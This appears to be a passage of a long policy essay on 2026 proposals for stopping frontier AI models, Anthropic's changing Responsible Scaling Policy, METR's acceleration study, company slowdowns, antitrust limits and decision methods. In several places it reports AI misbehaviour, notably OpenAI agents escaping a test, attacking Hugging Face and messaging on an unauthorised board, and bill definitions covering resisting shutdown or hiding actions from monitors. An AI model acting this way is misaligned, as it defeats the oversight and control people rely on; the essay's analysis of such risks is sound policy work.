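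Under Anthropic's draft bill, the company wins disputed cases, because the model can stay in use until the government has persuaded a judge. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, but also wants a meaningful standard of proof, because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. The newsletter replies that an AI disaster might be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. It adds that even workplace inspectors can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

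In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. According to CNA, the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. Cimino maintains that it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Since the two accounts differ, the wording evidently needs work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised a revision after the criticism, but Cimino made a firm commitment only on the parts that override state laws and offered just further discussion on the power to block models.

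Anthropic's framework had suggested a compromise in June. In an emergency, an agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems better than either bill because the agency could stop a model at once, but the government would still have to convince an independent judge.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, depends less on prediction. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Covered incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Investigators can often use a model's logs to establish what it did, even though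 experts may never agree on what it might do. The drawback is that the government cannot act until the first incident has happened.

It isn't clear whether the July escape would qualify as an incident, because the bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they got out. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could answer that the test was still running. Yet the bill's definition of an incident also includes any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which might cover even a chatbot that flatters its users.

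A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | Secretary of Commerce | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
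| What the government must establish | an imminent catastrophic risk | an imminent risk from one of three sources | that an incident has occurred |
| The model during the dispute | stopped | running | stopped |
| Who probably wins a close case | the government, if it acts | the company | the government, if it acts |

None of the three is automatic. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to automatic, because it would apply to every significantly more capable model unless an agency changed its length.

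### Whether a slow harm can be imminent

The law defines "imminent" more flexibly than everyday speech, in which a harm that takes decades cannot be imminent. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about petroleum waste in the ground, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it is present now, even if people will not feel its effects until later. Chemicals seeping towards a town's wells could qualify years before anyone drinks them. Under American workplace law, a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement can remove it.

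Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could adapt the workplace definition. If in eight years people will no longer be able to recover their influence, and a law takes ten years to pass and carry out, the danger is already imminent, even though nobody will notice much difference tomorrow. Kulveit and colleagues might find such figures plausible, but Cowen would not, and no measurement shows when the point of no return will come.

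The FRONTIER Act does not require the harm itself to be imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a Secretary could argue that a model likely to help terrorists in two years' time presents a risk now. The bill still doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because it requires a single incident, as California does. The order must also identify a particular model and the conduct that makes it dangerous, which is impossible if the harm comes from the combined effect of ten thousand useful products.

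Even if Congress removed these obstacles, the Secretary would have to renew a final order about 40 times to keep it in force for ten years, and make a new finding each time. A scheduled review suits a slow harm much better than an emergency power does, because legislators have time to debate each step.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

The US government has already stopped two AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company then needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users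 from American ones.

An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. It warned that the same standard could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

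The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never to restrict access by foreigners everywhere. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

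Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos about two weeks after the first letter. The suspension ended after nearly three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic agreed to restore Fable with additional cybersecurity safeguards.

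The episode shows that a government can act within days when it wants to, which weakens the argument that institutions are always too slow for AI. But the action clearly had only some parts of a conditional rule, namely a consequence and an official with authority. Nobody had announced a trigger or a threshold. The only public hint of a release condition came from the official who told Axios that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were worse than its rivals', and the company lost under that uncertainty because the government could act first.

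Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would normally have received notice and a chance to fix the problem, and Congress would have received the reasons within three days. The company would probably not have reached a judge, though, because the whole suspension was shorter than the 45 days a provisional order can last. Officials might not have used the Act at all. It would be the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who cited foreign espionage instead could probably still use export law. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the weakness put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk, which would have been difficult if other models had the same weakness.

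### Who would restrain the regulator?

An official who can suspend any frontier model can pressure every company that makes one, and the threat alone may be enough. A company that stands to lose billions from a suspension might drop a lawsuit against the government, or build a surveillance system it would otherwise have refused to build. Just Security notes that some people suspected the June letter was aimed at Anthropic in particular, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. No one has shown this, but it's hard to rule out while the reasons stay secret.

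The Cato Institute treats power over models as a free-speech issue and points to the lack of a public explanation in June. Bullock makes a related point in a comment that thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but thinks even someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker emergency power if a president could use it against a company he disliked.

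Companies might also capture the regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes from 1938, admitted no new major airlines over the next 40 years, which suited the existing ones. AI companies already spend heavily to influence the rules. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This is weak evidence of capture, because a company that sincerely wanted strict regulation would also lobby. Anthropic's draft is better evidence, because it would make the company's own models harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would, and it would override some state laws.

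The FRONTIER Act partly protects newcomers. A developer must hire an independent evaluator only if, over three years, it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. But each developer chooses its own evaluator, which gives the evaluator an incentive to be lenient. Before 2008, banks selling mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common fund.

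Courts are the most obvious protection against an abusive official, but they help only if a company can get to court before the damage is done and the judge can see the evidence. Expiry dates prevent a restriction from continuing just because nobody has lifted it, but renewal can become a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

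Published reasons let outsiders compare how different companies are treated, which nobody could do in June. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with secrets removed, but a provisional order that lapsed could remain unpublished.

Legislators can also divide the authority. The FRONTIER Act does this only weakly, because the Secretary must consult an under secretary but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act only after a specific violation, such as a missing test, or a finding of significant risk by the company or an independent evaluator. This would make it hard for an official to invent a danger to punish an enemy. But if the company picks the evaluator, it could choose one who is unlikely to report a risk that would let the agency act.

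An automatic rule gives officials fewer favours to trade, because they cannot exempt one company from a fixed cap or waiting period that applies to all. It moves the lobbying to the legislature, where more of it happens in public. Neither kind of rule does much to restrain a government that wants a dangerous model for itself. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so the Secretary could not suspend a model because of anything the Pentagon lawfully did with it.

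## Keeping the rule when it becomes costly: the record of company commitments from 2023 to 2026

AI companies wrote conditional rules for their own models before legislators took up the idea, so their record is the best evidence of what happens when such a rule starts to cost money. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these rules, and the company keeps every version online. Former OpenAI researchers worried about safety founded Anthropic, so if it had trouble keeping its rule, other companies would probably have more.

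### From the first promise to Claude Opus 4

The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. It promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind; in the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would decide what counted as the next level of danger before it had a dangerous model to sell.

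A year later Anthropic reported that it had broken the policy in several small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting a model to do its best. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months in the revised policy. It reasonably argued that rushing makes tests worse, and the three-day delay put nobody at risk.

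The policy faced a more serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Its staff had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but they could not rule it out, so they applied the safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. These included AI filters on questions and answers, rewards for people who reported ways around the filters, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Karnofsky's kind of if-then commitment worked much as intended here, since the company treated an ambiguous result as a positive one. But the safeguards were ready at launch, so the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished product that lacked them.

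About a week before the launch, Anthropic also made the security requirement slightly easier to meet. It amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a foreign state. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor.

The promise about ASL-4 caused a bigger argument. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" because an October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards that no longer had to be defined in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied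 that the company had originally also promised detailed tests for warning signs, which were missing.

Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because that policy no longer contained the promise. The company's board has to approve policy changes, in consultation with a trust meant to hold the company to its mission, and a document showing the edits was available online. But the main list of changes did not mention that the promise was gone. People who had relied on the promise since 2023 found out when the company reached the point where it would have applied.

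### The revision of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite that determination, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

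Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally", but it made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

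Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. Another reason it gave, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, was that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

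The point about competitors is a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, but it's a weaker explanation for dropping this one, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, "has not yet arisen". By the time it dropped the promise, however, the thresholds were closer and it had more to lose by pausing. If a company keeps a commitment only until that point, it does little more than it would have done anyway.

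thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the revision broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. A companion post describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's own description of its new safety roadmap is similar, since it calls the goals there "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. In April it added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do that without a policy.

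The new policy depends on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, and on outside reviews of those reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, had shown that the model could not automate research in key fields. The review caught real mistakes, but it did not give METR the power to delay anything.

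### METR's study at Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic's own work much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up that work. They received scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, data on the efficiency of training methods, and internal surveys and forecasts, and they conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

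In the part of the method that the public can follow, researchers plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Since then the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models noticeably affect the result. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include the newest unreleased models, and thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

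The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR therefore also considered the other evidence, and concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought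 and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure is missing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust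 its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what had caused the acceleration would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a fair point, but also a convenient one for Anthropic, because the same details are valuable trade secrets, as McCandlish said himself. A regulator with a legal right to the full report could check the evidence without publishing it.

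### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

The study mattered to the policy because Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The definition had changed several times:

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
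| April 2026 | As in February, but the doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities overall, not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026, as Cotra summarises it | Overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause |

The April clarification made a large difference. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast for overall progress to double, since progress also depends on training compute and on experiments that need chips. A threshold of doubled researcher productivity would therefore have taken effect much earlier than one of doubled overall progress. Anthropic said it had always meant overall progress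 and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. The February wording fits that meaning better, but a reader could have understood it either way.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident of this than before, because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR added that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

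In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market debut that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that the company had already met it. McCandlish replied to METR that he had reached many of the same conclusions, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold, but promised a report on that question in the following weeks.

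Part of the disagreement comes from what each side compares. Set Anthropic's earlier pace at 1 and its present pace at 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic is then moving twice as fast as it used to, but only

2 / 1.2 = 1.7

times as fast as it would without AI. Both the claim that progress has doubled and the denial that AI has doubled it could be correct. On Cotra's summary of the July wording, the comparison is with the past and AI need only be a plausible cause, which favours Cotra's conclusion.

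The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared the present pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was a quarter higher than METR's baseline, the present pace is 1.6 times that rate instead of twice. The policy also doesn't specify how to treat an uncertain estimate. Anthropic has reached the threshold if METR's best guess is enough, but not if the whole plausible range must be above 2.

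Clearer wording could have settled most of this. For example:

> The threshold is crossed when an outside evaluator's best estimate is that the company's capability index rose at least 1.8 times as fast over the past 12 months as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

With METR's estimate of 1.9, the answer is yes, whatever anyone believes about the cause. But this clause is easy to write now that the figures are known. In February nobody could be sure which index to trust or which period would make a fair baseline. thezvi notes that even Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A drafter who expected the same might have treated 1.3 as alarming and made it the threshold, and the clause would have been triggered long before November. Even a precise clause would not end the dispute over whether a rising index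 means danger.

Even a clear answer would not have slowed Anthropic down. In the February version, the company's own plans for this threshold are research projects on security, complete logs of its AI development, more alignment tests, better internal red teams and risk reports with outside review. These precautions are useful, but they allow training to continue. The November argument over the threshold was therefore mostly about what Anthropic should admit. If crossing it had meant a six-month halt, two weeks before the largest stock market debut on record, the company's lawyers would have had far more reason to argue over the wording.

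### The slowdowns of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, though mostly not because a rule required it.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework depends on a model's capabilities, not on whether it has escaped from a test, so OpenAI seems to have made this decision at the time rather than applied an existing rule. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. A rule anticipating this would have been hard to write, which is a reason to leave some discretion.

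OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of the three to a conditional rule, because a standard evidently existed and a test result stopped the release. In late September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have released the model without breaking any law. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision OpenAI had fixed beforehand. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

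Anthropic's delay was a new decision. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, so that staff could improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted this, and that Amodei wanted the company "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but Amodei did not say how much progress would be enough. The company introduced its 14-day wait at the same time.

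The six-week delay went further than Anthropic's stated policy. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had said earlier in the year that it would slow down or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same. Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, and the share price rose 15.9 percent that day, though a one-day rise is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

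So a written rule led to extra safeguards in 2025, while at least two of the three slowdowns in 2026 came from executives' judgement at the time. Executives can respond to events that a rule's drafters didn't foresee, and they may accept a delay more readily when they choose its length. But OpenAI slowed down after a public embarrassment, and Anthropic did so while asking Congress for a law. Neither company has shown that, without such pressure, it would stop for months because of the result of a test it had chosen years earlier.

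### How the promises gave way, and what a law would change

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing its rules and never announced that it would ignore the policy. It revised the promise to define ASL-4 before that promise became inconvenient, and it replaced the promise to pause before any model required a pause. Vague terms such as "dramatic acceleration" left further room, because a company can debate their meaning indefinitely. City AM describes the 2026 policy as allowing Anthropic to continue with a potentially dangerous model if a rival has already released a similar one. If every company had that exception, a release by the least careful one would allow the others to continue with similar models.

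A law would help most with the pressure from competitors. It could require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop at the same threshold, so that none of them fell behind the others by obeying. It wouldn't slow companies abroad unless other countries passed similar laws or the government restricted what those companies could buy. Under a law, people who don't profit directly from changing the rule would decide whether to change it, and a regulator could see the evidence that METR had to leave out.

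California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can punish a company for violating its framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

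Making a promise enforceable can also make companies promise less, because a company that can be sued over its safety promises will be careful to make only those it is sure it can keep. In a filing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, Anthropic included a disclaimer that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi reports. About four weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

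Legislatures also abandon rules that become hard to keep. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set falling limits on the federal deficit, reaching zero by 1991, and required automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded them. When the cuts began to look painful, Congress moved the date to 1993, and in 1990, facing still larger cuts, it replaced the system. The system lasted only about five years, even though it was precise, automatic and binding on everyone concerned. An AI law might last longer if the public feared AI more than it feared deficits. Congress did at least have to make its changes by public vote, so opponents could campaign against them.

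### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Companies might try to solve the problem of competitors without a law by agreeing to slow down together. That could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

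Much depends on how the court classifies the agreement. Courts reject some agreements between competitors, such as those whose only purpose is to fix prices or limit production, without considering any justification. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Even then, safety is hard to use as a defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not overrule it. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them reckless would be making much the same argument.

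Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively. A statute on cooperative research partly protects joint projects. Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside companies is legally safer still, because each company can do it alone. Companies acting without the government can therefore agree more easily on safeguards or tests than on the speed of progress, even if speed is what worries them.

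A company may lawfully slow down alone, but publicly offering to slow down if others do carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although there was no agreement. An offer about safety is much easier to defend than one about prices. Still, Anthropic now holds calls with investors too, and its lawyers will give some attention to its promises to match other developers' precautions.

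Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. Congress could exempt agreements that an agency had approved. It could also impose the limit by law, in which case the companies would not need an agreement.

### What the White House accord requires

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not do either. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the text is two pages long. Each company agrees to four kinds of oversight:

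- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Several signatories had recently reported incidents that would have broken this fairly strong promise, but the accord attaches no penalty to breaking it. Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Mascellino. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner,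 Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other".

The accord lacks most of what a conditional rule needs. It names some harms, but it sets no threshold at which a company must do more and doesn't require a company to delay or withdraw a model. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the company is supposed to fix them, but may keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act against a company that deceived its customers about these controls, but it would have a hard time proving that they were not "robust", the accord's word for them.

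The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to thezvi, OpenAI has cited this part of the accord to support its proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss. Meetings about how to test models are probably safe under antitrust law, but a limit on how good a model may become is much closer to a limit on output. The president's signature would not protect the companies. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court said officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised.

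## Comparing risk-specific rules with a general slowdown

Since companies can't easily agree on a slowdown among themselves, a legislature has to decide whether to impose one or to write rules against particular harms. The usual method is to multiply each policy's loss in each possible future by the probability of that future, then pick the policy with the lowest total. AI experts disagree about the probabilities, so people who study deep uncertainty recommend other methods.

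In robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, analysts start from a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They test the policy in many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, revise it to do better in those conditions, and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably in every plausible future, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them. They also choose signposts, which are measurable events that would prompt the government to reconsider the policy.

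*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI emergencies and describes how Britain planned for one predicted danger, an influenza pandemic. That danger topped the country's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19. A risk-specific rule can fail in the same way if its drafter names the right kind of danger but gets the details wrong.

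In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities a government might have across four kinds of scenario, including loss of control and concentration of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, which suggests that a government could start preparing before it decides how much risk to accept. The evidence is tentative because the researchers gave the ratings themselves, with at most two of them rating each item. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger event, and their four kinds do not include gradual disempowerment.

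A second method, minimax regret, gives a more definite answer. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. "Regret" is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best available policy for that world. The analyst finds each policy's largest regret in any world, then chooses the policy with the smallest such figure. The method doesn't require probabilities, but the analyst still has to list the possible worlds and estimate each policy's loss in each one.

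### Three policies in three worlds

Suppose a legislature is choosing between no rule, a risk-specific rule and a general slowdown. It considers three worlds plausible: one with the danger that the specific rule names, one with a danger that the rule doesn't name, and one with no danger. The table gives invented losses, with the regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Named danger | Unnamed danger | No danger | Average loss | Largest regret |
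|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 (80) | 100 (50) | 0 (0) | 66.7 | 80 |
| Risk-specific rule | 20 (0) | 90 (40) | 5 (5) | 38.3 | 40 |
| General slowdown | 40 (20) | 50 (0) | 30 (30) | 40 | 30 |

The specific rule does best against the danger it names. Against an unnamed danger, the loss is 90 under the specific rule and 50 under a slowdown, so the rule's regret is 40. The slowdown's largest regret is 30, which occurs if it turns out to be unnecessary. A legislature that used minimax regret would therefore choose the slowdown. A legislature that thought the three worlds equally likely and compared average losses would narrowly favor the specific rule.

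Small changes in these numbers reverse the result. If an unnecessary slowdown caused a loss of 45 instead of 30, the slowdown's largest regret and average loss would both be 45, and the specific rule would do better on both tests. The specific rule would also do better on both if the slowdown were less effective than assumed. For example, if the slowdown cut the loss from an unnamed danger only to 65, the specific rule's largest regret would fall to 25.

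Which policy has the lower expected loss depends almost entirely on the probability of the world with the unnamed danger. With the original figures, the slowdown does better only if that probability exceeds a cut-off between 33 and 38 percent, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other two worlds.

Calero's objection concerns only the 90 in the table. If experts could define every serious harm and knew how to prevent it, a drafter could lower that number to about 20, but few of Calero's opponents think experts can do this. The opponents mostly dispute the 30, which depends on how much society loses by waiting for a useful technology, and the 50, which depends on whether anybody would use the extra time well. Some doubt that the unnamed danger exists.

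Minimax regret also has a weakness that an advocate could exploit, because the answer depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds a complete halt, which would lose 10 to the unnamed danger but 80 if there were no danger. The specific rule's largest regret doubles to 80, although the rule is the same. Adding an option that nobody would choose therefore makes the slowdown win again, even if an unnecessary slowdown loses 45.

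### How much safety a slowdown buys

The loss of 50 depends on the assumption that people learn something useful while they wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan examines this assumption with a model of a company whose AI has just learned to do all of the company's software engineering. The company normally uses 50 percent of its computing to make its AI more capable, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to build AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task, and there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

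Gan writes the danger at any moment, as a rate per month, like this:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from using the current model, *k* × speed is the danger from moving on to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If the company goes half as fast, it still moves through the same series of models, so the total danger from advancing stays the same. The danger from use grows because each model is used for longer. A steady slowdown therefore helps only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime.

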